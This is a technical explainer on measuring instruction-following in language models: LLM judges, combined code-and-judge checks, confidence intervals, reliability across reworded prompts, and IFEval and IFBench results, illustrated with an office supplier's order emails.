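*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts and rubrics written by experts, with up to 20 rubric items per prompt. Many of its 1,645 prompts are conversations in which an early instruction still applies several messages later. One rubric is for a list of hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven items require that there are five to eight hikes, that each trail name is bold, italic and underlined, that one to three paragraphs follow each name, that the hikes run from shortest to longest, that each section ends with a time, that the time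 has the form "Xhrs Xmins", and that new trails replace two from an earlier message. The reply printed in the paper fails only the item on trail names, which are bold but neither italic nor underlined. A program could check nearly all of these items once it had found the sections. *AdvancedIF* nevertheless uses o3-mini to judge every item, which avoids writing hundreds of small programs but means the judge can make mistakes on easy items.

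A reply passes AdvancedIF only if it meets every item, so small error rates add up. If a judge is right on 95% of items and its errors are independent, it will get all seven verdicts on the hikes right only about 70% of the time. Averaging the verdicts gives a steadier score. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows that with independent errors, the average of *K* verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4*K*), compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict on the whole reply. But an average gives partial credit to a reply that the next program in the pipeline may reject.

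### How often judges agree with people

Simple agreement rates can make a judge look better than it is, because most constraints are met. In Lee and colleagues' test, people labelled each constraint as met, partly met or not met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge and matched 85.8% of the labels. But 555 of the 653 labels were "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would have matched 85.0%. GPT-5.2 matched only 80.9% even with reasoning, but it was still more useful than a judge that always answers "met", which would never find a failure. Most of the judges labelled partly met constraints "met" more often than "partly met".

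A better measure is the *F1 score* on failures. It combines the share of reported failures that are real with the share of real failures that the judge reports, and reaches 1 only if both are 100%. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, which covers style and content as well as format, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.68 on failures. A separate group of people scored 0.74 against the same labels, so part of the shortfall reflects real ambiguity. Small models scored much lower, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 0.30 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 0.15. The judges did better on numerical and format constraints than on style or on fitting a social situation.

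In a study by He and colleagues, o3-mini's agreement with human experts averaged an F1 of 0.72, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.52 before they trained it as a judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) checks formatting and vocabulary with functions, and meaning and legal requirements with GPT-4o-mini. It reports an agreement of 0.82 between GPT-4o-mini and people. That is much higher than the same model's 59% on VFF, though the two numbers measure different things.

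The choice of judge can matter more than the differences a test is meant to measure. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By GPT-5.1's verdicts the model scored 55%, and by GPT-4o's it scored 80%. When each judge considered one item per call and gave its reasons before the verdict, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. With reasons in both cases, putting one item in each call instead of the whole checklist raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 82%, at the price of many more calls. (This is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on passes and on failures, for which guessing scores 50%.)

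Showing the judge only the relevant part of a document also helps. *LIFT* (2026) tested judges on 305 pairs of a constraint and a reply, 78 of which people considered violations. When Gemma-4-31B received the whole document, it accepted 292 of the 305 pairs, so it caught at most 13 of the 78 violations. Every judge that received only the part the constraint applied to did better than every judge that received the whole document.

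Agreement among several judges can also indicate which verdicts to trust. On 506 difficult cases that people had labelled, Pan and colleagues found that four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. The split cases are therefore the ones worth sending to a person.

### A mixed check for one prompt

For a mixed check, *VerIF* either averages or multiplies a score from code and a score from a judge. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, average scores from code, from a rubric and for overall quality. On the type of test where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked 29% of the right replies, their combination raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 62% to 71%, and an older model of similar size from 34% to 54%. Not all of the gain comes from the code, because the rubric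 was also new.

When another program will read the reply, multiplying the scores is safer than averaging them, because a polite letter in broken JSON would still average 0.5.

Suppose the office supplier's staplers arrive a week late and a small model has to draft a reply to the customer. The prompt has four constraints:

| Constraint | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is one JSON object with two text fields, `subject` and `body` | Code | Parses it and compares field names and types |
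| `body` has at most 80 words | Code | Splits at the spaces and counts |
| The first sentence of `body` apologizes for the delay | Code, then judge | Code cuts out the sentence; the judge reads only that |
| `body` does not blame the courier | Judge | Reads only `body` |

As a working rule, code checks everything it can count or parse, and a judge model checks only what remains. The third constraint needs both. Wen and colleagues point out that code often can't find the part of a reply that a constraint applies to, such as the titles when a prompt asks for ten titles of no more than eight words each. Here the JSON field makes the relevant text easy to find, though a sentence splitter may still mistake the period in "Dr." for the end of a sentence.

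The code runs first. If it returns a fail, the draft fails and the judge isn't called. Otherwise, the software sends the judge the two remaining questions in separate calls, asking each time for a brief reason and then a yes or no. If the judge's answer is unreadable, the software should ask again or pass the draft to a person instead of recording a fail, because the error is in the judge's output.

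The small model shouldn't judge its own drafts, because models of that size detect few failures. A commercial judge would do better, but it would also receive the customer's letter, which running the small model privately is meant to prevent. The supplier can avoid this by testing with invented letters. For live letters, it can run only the code checks and have an employee read the draft, or use a larger judge on its own hardware.

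The last step is to test the check on a sample that people have labelled without seeing its verdicts. The sample should include enough passes and enough fails. Suppose 1,000 drafts satisfy the code, and the judge accepts 900 and rejects 100. An employee reads 50 from each group and finds that five of the accepted drafts do blame the courier or fail to apologize, while ten of the rejected ones are fine. At those rates, about 90 of the 900 accepted drafts are bad and 20 of the 100 rejected ones are good, so the true pass rate is about 83%, not 90%. This estimate is rough, since five errors in 50 could mean anywhere from about 30 to 200 bad drafts among the 900. The employee should also read some of the drafts that the code rejected, and repeat the test whenever the judge model or its prompt changes.

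## Measuring how reliably a model follows format instructions

Once the office supplier has a tested checker, it can run a small model on a batch of prompts and count how many outputs pass. The pass rate depends on what counts as a pass and on which prompts are in the batch.

### Two ways to count a pass

Suppose the model drafts five replies to customers. Each must have at most 80 words, contain the order number and end with the line "The Orders Team".

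| Draft | At most 80 words | Order number | Closing line | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Instruction-level accuracy* is the share of individual constraints met, here 12 out of 15, or 80%. *Prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts whose reply meets every constraint, here two out of five, or 40%. If draft 2 had broken all three constraints and the other drafts none, instruction-level accuracy would still be 80%, but prompt-level accuracy would rise to 80%.

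The supplier needs the prompt-level figure if its software rejects every reply that contains a fault. Instruction-level results are more useful for fixing faults, because the separate columns show which constraint the model keeps breaking.

If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With *c* constraints and a pass rate of *p* for each, the prompt-level rate, which is the share of responses that meet every constraint, is *p* to the power *c*. The order checker tests four constraints, so for 95% of orders to pass, the model would have to meet each constraint about 98.7% of the time.

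Real failures are often related, since a rambling draft may both exceed the word limit and leave out the closing line. The model in the example would pass 90% of prompts if the three kinds of failure always occurred together, and 70% if no two ever did. The 73% for independent failures is therefore close to the worst case.

Results from Pyatkin and colleagues suggest that multiplying the pass rates for individual constraints still gives a fair first estimate of how often a reply meets all of them. They collected replies from five models, with 8 to 405 billion parameters, to prompts with one to five constraints. On average, about 16% of the replies met every constraint. Of these fully correct replies, 54% answered prompts with one constraint and 2% answered prompts with five. If there were equal numbers of prompts at each level and each constraint were met independently 44% of the time, these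 three figures would be 15%, 57% and 2%.

### How far off a score can be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. Another draw would give a somewhat different score. For results that are either pass or fail, the *standard error*, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

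where *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of prompts. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If many people repeated the test with fresh prompts, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

| Score | Prompts | Margin either side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 541 (the size of IFEval) | 3.4 points |
| 50% | 300 (the size of IFBench) | 5.7 points |
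| 80% | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 80% | 50 | 11.1 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. The margin accounts only for chance variation in which prompts were sampled, not for a faulty checker or for test emails that are tidier than the ones customers send.

The formula is unreliable in small tests, especially near 0% and 100%. If a model passes 20 prompts out of 20, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the interval has no width and the model appears perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known pass rates. At 100 prompts, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the *Wilson interval*, a formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For 20 passes out of 20, both give a lower limit of 84%.

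A model can pass 300 prompts in a row and still have a failure rate near 1%. If it fails on 1% of prompts, it passes each one with probability 0.99, so its chance of passing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a supplier with 200 orders a day, a 1% failure rate means two lost orders a day. In general, after *n* passes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes without a failure.

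Measuring a very low failure rate precisely is harder still. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes ten million runs. They also found that failures on mathematics problems cluster on particular inputs. When they varied the names and numbers in one problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water. The model kept converting the cup into teaspoons unnecessarily.

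Format failures may cluster in the same way. A product called `12" ruler` contains a quotation mark, which JSON allows inside a text value only after a backslash. A model that always omits the backslash will fail on every order for that ruler, and 300 test emails about paper and staplers won't reveal the problem. Kim and colleagues search for the inputs that cause failures, sample those more often, and weight the results to recover the overall rate. In their best case, this reduced the number of runs by a factor of 156. A small business can use the first step and deliberately look for emails that are likely to cause failures.

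### Comparisons and repeated runs

Suppose a new system prompt raises the supplier's pass rate on the same 300 emails from 80% to 84%. If the supplier treats the two runs as unrelated tests, the margin of error on this 4-point improvement is 6.1 points, so it could be luck. The two prompts got the same result on 280 of the emails. The new prompt passed 16 that the old one failed, and failed four that the old one passed. When the supplier calculates the standard error from these email-by-email differences, the margin falls to 2.9 points and the interval no longer includes zero. Miller recommends this *paired* comparison whenever two models or prompts run on the same questions, because it gives a more precise estimate from the same data.

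Related prompts make a test less precise than its size suggests. One benchmark that Miller analysed has 2,500 school mathematics questions, but they are translations of only 250 problems. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.62 when he grouped them by problem. By that measure, the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 unrelated ones.

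Replies to the same prompt are also correlated. Liquid AI, a developer of small models, runs a version of *IFBench* that gives a model each of the 300 prompts five times at a temperature of 0.6 and uses loose scoring. At a score of 50%, the margin of error would be 2.5 points if all 1,500 replies were independent. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the prompts, as in one of Miller's examples, the margin is about 3.9 points. A single run would have a margin of 5.7 points, so repeats help, but each further repeat would help less because there are still only 300 prompts.

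Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove variation between runs, unless the model will also run at 0 in practice. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right on each one is spread evenly between one third and 1. It scores 67% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it always correctly answers the questions where it had a better than even chance and always fails the rest, so its score rises to 75%. Testing at 0 would therefore overestimate how well the model performs at 1.

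### Ten versions of the same prompt

Customers word their orders differently, but a benchmark usually tests only one wording of each prompt. Dong and colleagues measured how models perform when the wording and details change. They call prompts with similar intent but small differences "cousin prompts", and score a model on each group of them together. For a test case with *k* versions, *reliable@k* is 1 if the model passes all *k* and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the average over all cases. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary prompt-level accuracy.

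Their benchmark, IFEval++, expands each of IFEval's 541 prompts into ten versions: the original and three of each kind of alteration.

| Version | Example | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words | At least 400 words |
| Rephrased | The same request and limit in different words | At least 400 words |
| Distractor added | The original plus a demand for plain text with one blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
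| Reconfigured | The same blog post with around 450 words | Around 450 words |

The checker ignores the added demand in the third version, so a reply fails only if it breaks an original constraint. Some constraints, such as JSON output, have no number to change, so the researchers kept the constraint and changed the task.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 26 of them open-weight, using strict scoring and temperature 0. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% on the original prompts to 22.2% on all ten versions. GPT-5, the most reliable, fell from 95.9% to 78.4%. These are drops of 35.8 and 17.5 percentage points, which they report relative to the starting scores, as 61.8% and 18.3%.

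Part of any such drop is arithmetic. Reliable@10 can't exceed the score on the original prompts, and every further version is another chance to fail. A fairer comparison is *pass^k*, the share of prompts that a model passes in all *k* runs of the same wording. (The similar-looking *pass@k* counts a success if any of the runs passes.) For four models, the researchers ran every original prompt ten times at temperature 1:

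| Model | Original prompt, one run | Original prompt, all ten runs | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Qwen3-8B lost about 17 points through repetition alone and another 12 when the prompts also varied. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the losses were 20 and 18 points. The split between the two losses is approximate, because the repeated runs used a temperature of 1 and the altered prompts a temperature of 0. Still, rerunning a prompt misses many of the failures that rewording it exposes.

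The failures were far from independent; a model that can handle one version of a prompt can usually handle the others. If Qwen3-8B had an independent 87.6% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten in only 27% of cases, less than half the measured rate.

Rephrasing lowered scores the least. Qwen3-8B passed the original and all three rephrased versions in 79.5% of cases, compared with 72.8% with distractors and 69.9% with reconfigured prompts. The last two changes can also make a prompt harder. For example, "around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400". The overall drop therefore doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

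Models can also rank differently on reliability than on accuracy. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open-weight models on the original prompts, behind Qwen3-8B, but seventh on reliable@10, ahead of Qwen3-8B. Their reliable@10 scores differ by less than 3 points, so their order on that measure could be due to chance.

Dong and colleagues broke down the results of six large models by type of constraint, and JSON looked surprisingly fragile. The average for JSON fell from 92.5% to 56.8% when the models had to pass all ten versions, while the average for a title in double angle brackets fell only from 99.1% to 96.0%. But the JSON scores differ by multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests there were only 17 test cases. All six models scored between 53% and 65% on this stricter measure, so a few faulty cases could have lowered every score. The result justifies testing JSON on many different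 emails, but it is too little evidence to say how fragile JSON is in general.

### The word-count test

Dong and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that varied only the length limit. They turned 48 of IFEval's word-limit prompts into templates. A program then filled each template with every combination of a relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and a word count from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. The three relations, 76 word counts and 48 templates produced 10,944 prompts, which they ran on Qwen3-8B.

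The pass rate jumped up and down from one length to the next. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" turned many passes into failures, although any reply that meets the first limit also meets the second. The model must have written different replies because of this trivial change. "Around" was the hardest of the three relations, and the larger Qwen3-32B was unstable too. Each pass rate on the curve is based on only 48 prompts, so three more passes or failures would move it by 6 percentage points, and the exact position of a peak or dip means little.

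It's best to test a word limit at the value the live prompt will use, because a good result at 100 words doesn't guarantee a good result at 110.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could barely predict whether they would follow a prompt's format instructions, so asking them in advance is not a reliable shortcut. In the study, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 9 for 1,200 prompts, half of which it had followed. A prompt the model had followed got a higher rating than one it hadn't 55% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 52% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained on the models' internal activity reached 76% for both, which is still too low to replace a test.

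### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

IFEval++ keeps IFEval's 25 types of constraint, while IFBench replaces them with 58 new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote these by hand, some from suggestions by people who use language models and others to cover skills such as counting and copying. They made most prompts by adding one or two of these constraints to a request from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used requests that had never been made public so that no model could have trained on them.

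Some of the constraints resemble ordinary office work, such as producing a table of comma-separated values with given columns or a reply that follows a fixed template. Others are closer to word puzzles, such as writing ten palindromes of at least five letters or using only words whose length is a prime number.

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, but leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. The 8B version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.7% and 31.3%. These gaps of 43 to 54 points are far too large to be sampling error. The number of constraints per prompt can't explain them either, because IFBench prompts have at most two and IFEval prompts have up to three.

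Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models *overfit* to IFEval, meaning they have learned its 25 constraint types rather than a general ability to follow constraints. They suggest a plausible cause, which is that developers often generate training data for this skill. The report on one large model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes using IFEval's own list of constraint types to generate such data.

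The gap may also arise because the new constraints are harder. The researchers say they set out to include challenging ones, so a model with no special training on IFEval would probably also score lower on IFBench. We can't tell from the gap alone how much comes from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty.

Two of their training experiments come closer to separating the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty, because only the training changed and the test stayed the same. In the first, they trained an 8B Tülu model on 29 constraint types found in neither benchmark, plus between 5 and 25 types from IFEval. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score changed little. In the second, they trained a model on one range of numbers and tested it on another, for example with limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It scored lower than a model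 trained on the same range as the test. The difficulty of the test prompts can't explain either result, so familiarity with the constraints does raise scores. But leaving letter-case constraints or simple formats such as titles and bullet points out of the training barely changed the overall IFEval score.

The evidence that difficulty matters is equally good. Before this training, the Tülu model scored 45% on IFBench's counting constraints, 35% on formats, 13% on constraints about sentences and 7% on constraints about words. All of these types were new, so novelty alone doesn't explain the range well. After training on the 29 other types and IFEval's 25, the model reached 92.2% on IFEval but only 44.6% on IFBench.

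Both explanations are therefore partly right, but these experiments can't show how much of the gap each one accounts for. A better test would pair old and new constraints that people rate as equally difficult, then compare the scores within each pair. For the office supplier, IFEval may score a model too high if the model was trained on IFEval's constraints, while IFBench may score it too low because it includes puzzles much stranger than an order form. Neither score can replace a test on the supplier's own emails.

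### A protocol for one's own prompts

Inspect Evals offers IFEval as an installable Python package, which is useful for a first comparison of several models. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates intervals for paired and grouped results. For the supplier's own format, the order checker and a few lines of code are enough.

1. Collect about 300 real emails that played no part in writing the prompt. Add a separate set of awkward ones, with quotation marks in product names, very long orders or missing details. Report the two sets separately, because the awkward emails would distort the everyday pass rate.
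2. Test exactly what will run in practice, including the system prompt, the temperature and the quantized model file. Liquid AI tests each quantized version of a model separately instead of relying on the score of the full-precision original.
3. Before the run, write down what counts as a pass and what rate would be good enough. If another program reads the output, use prompt-level accuracy with strict scoring.
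4. Run each email once. If emails are scarce, run each one several times, but average the results for each email before calculating the standard error.
5. Report the number of emails and a Wilson interval with the score. Python's SciPy library calculates the interval:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

result = binomtest(k=291, n=300)   # 291 passes out of 300
print(result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson"))
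```

For 291 passes, the score is 97% and the interval runs from 94.4% to 98.4%.

6. Choose 30 or more of the emails and write nine variations of each. Reword some, add an irrelevant remark to others, and change the products or quantities in the rest. Count how many emails pass in all ten versions. With only 30 emails the margin can reach 18 points, so this step is mainly a way to find failures.
7. After any change to the model or the prompt, run the old and new versions on the same emails and compare them pair by pair. When a live order fails, add its email to the awkward set.

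## How far small models lag, and why

In scores published during 2026, the best small models come close to much larger ones at following constraints. The table gives results on IFEval and on IFBench, which uses less familiar constraints. Alibaba's Qwen team published the scores for Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba Cloud published the comparison of the largest Qwen3.5 model with commercial models. The Granite scores come from IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), and the Grok score comes from *IFBench Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

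| Model | Parameters | IFEval | IFBench | Scores from | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 91.5% | 64.5% | early 2026 | unspecified |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 8B | – | 79.3% | August 2026 | prompt-level |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 95.0% | 76.5% | early 2026 | unspecified |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 30B | – | 77.2% | August 2026 | prompt-level |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 88.9% | 69.0% | early 2026 | unspecified |
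| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 92.6% | 76.5% | early 2026 | unspecified |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | undisclosed | 90.9% | 58.0% | early 2026 | unspecified |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 93.5% | 70.4% | early 2026 | unspecified |
| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 94.8% | 75.4% | early 2026 | unspecified |
| Grok 4.3 | undisclosed | – | 83.3% | 2026 | unspecified |

These scores are only roughly comparable. Neither Qwen nor IBM states whether its scoring was strict or loose, and scores also vary with who runs the test. Qwen reports 51.7% on IFBench for its older Qwen3-235B, whereas the Chinese company Qihoo 360 lists two versions of that model at 42.3% and 47.5% in *Light-IF-8B*, a model card (the description a developer publishes with a model's weights). On a test of 300 prompts, chance can shift a score by about five points either way, so a difference of a few points between two rows means little. Claude 4.5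 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models.

Granite 4.2 8B and a model built from it, TwIL-8B, both score above 70% on IFBench. The company webAI made TwIL-8B by training Granite further on mathematics, code and instruction following, and reports a score of 74.4%, according to a news summary, Le Fil IA's *webAI lance TwIL-8B, un modèle de raisonnement de 8,8 milliards de paramètres* (2026). In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

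Some of the rankings are odd enough to cast doubt on what IFBench now measures. Claude 4.5 Opus scored slightly below Qwen3.5-4B, which reached 59.2%, and far below IBM's 3B model, which reached 74.3%. The 3B model is unlikely to be better at following instructions in general, and targeted training is a likelier explanation. IBM ended its training with reinforcement learning on tasks that included instruction following and structured output, mostly with rewards that a program can verify. Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench with 29 training constraints and their checkers, so developers can now prepare for this kind of test much as they did for IFEval.

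Single-run scores also understate how far small models lag in daily use. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 led Qwen3-8B by 8 points on IFEval's original prompts, but by 20 when a model had to pass all ten versions of each prompt.

### What small models scored two years earlier

The gap was much wider among models from 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues tested several of them on VFF, their set of prompts with one, two or three randomly chosen constraints, before doing any training of their own. The last column gives the calculated share of three-constraint prompts each model would pass if its failures were independent.

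| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 50.9% | 22.0% | 9.3% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.2% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 60.4% | 31.9% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 48.1% | 21.4% | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 55.6% | 26.5% | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 65.6% | 40.0% | 23.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.9% | 34.1% | 16.4% | 24.9% |

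GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model in the comparison, passed 53.3% of prompts with two constraints and 35.3% with three. Its pass rate with three constraints was more than twice that of LLaMA-3-8B, but it still failed almost two-thirds of those prompts.

Small differences between models grow as prompts add constraints. LLaMA-3-70B passed 9% more one-constraint prompts than LLaMA-3-8B, but 49% more three-constraint prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues collected replies to prompts with up to five constraints and found an even wider spread. An 8B Llama 3 model met every constraint in 6% of its replies, a 405B Llama 3.1 model in 21%, and a 72B Qwen model in 26%.

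### Why three constraints are harder than three times one

LLaMA-3-8B met a single constraint 60.4% of the time. If it met each constraint in a longer prompt independently at that rate, it would pass 36% of prompts with two constraints (0.604²) and 22% with three (0.604³). It actually passed 32% and 16%. Each figure is based on about 7,000 prompts, so sampling error can't account for the difference. Wang and colleagues also report another run of the same model, with scores that differ by less than a percentage point.

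For every model in the table, the share of fully correct replies is below the figure expected if failures were independent. This is unusual. When failures tend to occur together, for example because some requests are easier than others, the share rises above that figure.

One possible reason is that constraints interfere with each other, so a model that could meet each one alone finds it harder to meet them together. Suppose a reply to a customer must list six products, contain no commas and stay under 40 words. Without commas, the model has to put "and" between the products or give each its own line, and each extra "and" counts toward the word limit. A careful writer could still meet all three constraints, but would have fewer ways to do it.

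The other possibility is that some prompts have conflicting constraints, which no single reply can meet. If one in eight of the two-constraint prompts were impossible, LLaMA-3-8B's expected score would fall from 36.4% to 31.9%, its actual score. If one in four of the three-constraint prompts were impossible, its expected score would fall from 22.0% to 16.5%, close to the actual 15.8%. Those proportions fit the human ratings of conflict in VFF, which averaged 1.5 for two constraints and 2.0 for three on a scale from 1 to 5. Those averages would result if the impossible prompts got the worst rating and the rest got the best.

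The match may be a coincidence. The raters saw only 100 prompts, and mild conflict in most of them would produce the same averages. Also, impossible prompts would lower every model's score by the same proportion, but at three constraints LLaMA-2-13B fell 13% short of its independent figure and GPT-3.5 fell 34% short. Still, conflict could explain a good part of the shortfall. Removing every VFF prompt that people rate as conflicting and scoring the models again would test this directly.

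Neither explanation is specific to small models, since GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B fell short by at least as large a proportion as LLaMA-3-8B. The problem is worse for small models in practice because they start from a lower success rate on each constraint. The office supplier can therefore help by giving the model as few constraints as possible at once. For example, its own software could add the closing line to every letter.

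### Size or training

Developers usually release a family of models at several sizes, with similar training for each. Comparing sizes within a family gives a rough idea of how much size contributes, and comparing families at the same size does the same for training. The table lists IFBench scores for both comparisons. The Qwen3 scores are from *Light-IF-8B*, and the others are from the developers.

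| Family | 3–4B | 8–9B | 27–32B | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (2025) | 38.2% | 41.7% | 38.4% | 42.3% (235B) |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 59.2% | 64.5% | 76.5% | 76.5% (397B) |
| Granite 4.2 (2026) | 74.3% | 79.3% | 77.2% | – |

Size made no visible difference in Qwen3. The 235B model has almost sixty times as many parameters as the 4B model but scored only four points higher, a gap that could be due to chance. The family's IFEval scores also varied little, from 87.7% to 88.8%.

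In the Qwen3.5 family, size does matter up to a point. The 27B model beat the 9B model by 12 points, more than chance would explain, but the 397B model did no better than the 27B one. Another model in the family has 35 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each token, a design called *mixture of experts*. It scored 70.2%, according to Qwen, which is above the 9B model but below the 27B model, which has fewer parameters in total but uses all of them for every token.

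Granite's 8B model scored two points above its 30B model, a gap that could again be due to chance. IBM's *Granite* page labels these scores pass@1, the share of prompts that a model passes in a single attempt. The 30B score of 77.17% would be 231.5 passes out of 300, so IBM presumably averaged at least two runs. The Granite models weren't trained identically either, as the 30B model had an extra round of supervised fine-tuning weighted towards agent tasks.

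Scores differ more between model families than within them. At 8 to 9 billion parameters, they range from 41.7% to 79.3%. IBM built Granite 4.2 8B from the pretrained base model of the previous version, Granite 4.1 8B, which has the same number of parameters. Granite 4.1 8B scored 38.6% in Artificial Analysis's tests, as listed in Design for Online's *IBM: Granite 4.1 8B*, 41 points below its successor. The gap can't come from size. Some of it may come from differences between the two testers, but most must come from the later stages of training and from the reasoning mode that IBM added.

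Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both generations and also found a large change, with Qwen3.5-397B scoring 28 points higher on IFBench than Qwen3-235B. The newer model is larger too, but within Qwen3.5 the score did not improve from 27B to 397B.

The same pattern appears in the older VFF results. LLaMA-3-8B beat LLaMA-2-70B at one, two and three constraints, and by 68.2% to 44.4% on IFEval under strict scoring. Performance barely differed between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA 2. Someone choosing a model for fixed formats should therefore check how recent it is and whether its developer trained it on verifiable constraints before paying for a larger one.

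A 3B model that follows formats nearly as well as larger models in its family can still get more answers wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, IBM's 3B, 8B and 30B models answered 55%, 64% and 66% correctly. On a multilingual knowledge test, they scored 28%, 61% and 67%.

### What a reasoning mode adds

Many recent models generate intermediate text, usually called reasoning or thinking, before the reply. In Granite 4.2, the software can switch this on or off for each prompt. With reasoning on, the prompt ends with a marker that opens the reasoning section, so the model fills it in before replying. With reasoning off, the prompt contains an empty, already closed reasoning section, and the model goes straight to the reply. Granite 4.2 also has a low-effort setting for shorter reasoning.

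In principle, a reasoning section helps with formats because the model can use it to draft an answer, count the words and correct the draft before writing the reply that the checker evaluates. Without one, the checker evaluates the model's first draft.

The evidence on how much reasoning before replying helps is mixed. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same base model, but only R1 reasons before it replies. *Light-IF-8B* reports that R1 scored 86.3% on IFEval and 41.5% on IFBench, while V3 scored 85.9% and 40.5%. Reasoning seems to have contributed almost nothing to these scores, perhaps because R1's training focused on problems such as mathematics and code rather than on output constraints.

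A comparison of two small models by Pyatkin and colleagues suggests a larger effect. The researchers trained an 8B Tülu model and a 7B Qwen2.5 model on verifiable constraints, then compared them. They trained the Qwen model with a template that has it reason first, and allowed it up to 10,240 tokens during training, compared with 2,048 for Tülu.

| IFBench group | Tülu 8B, no reasoning template | Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning template |
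|---|---|---|
| Formats | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Counting | 53.1% | 67.7% |
| Words | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Sentences | 36.7% | 71.1% |

The two models come from different developers and started from different stages of training, so reasoning isn't the only possible cause of the gap. But the models were nearly equal on formats and far apart on sentences and words, where drafting and counting should help most, which suggests that reasoning contributed.

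Reasoning can also be too shallow to help. Qihoo 360 attributes some failures to follow instructions to "lazy reasoning" and trains its models to preview the requirements and check their own work, according to the hosting company Featherless' description of one of those models, *Light-IF-4B* (2025). Qihoo's 8B model scored 47.3% on IFBench, against 41.7% for Qwen3-8B. That difference could be due to chance, although the score more than doubled on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark.

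A cleaner experiment would run one small model with reasoning on and off, using the same weights, prompts and temperature. This is easy with Granite, and the supplier could use its own test emails.

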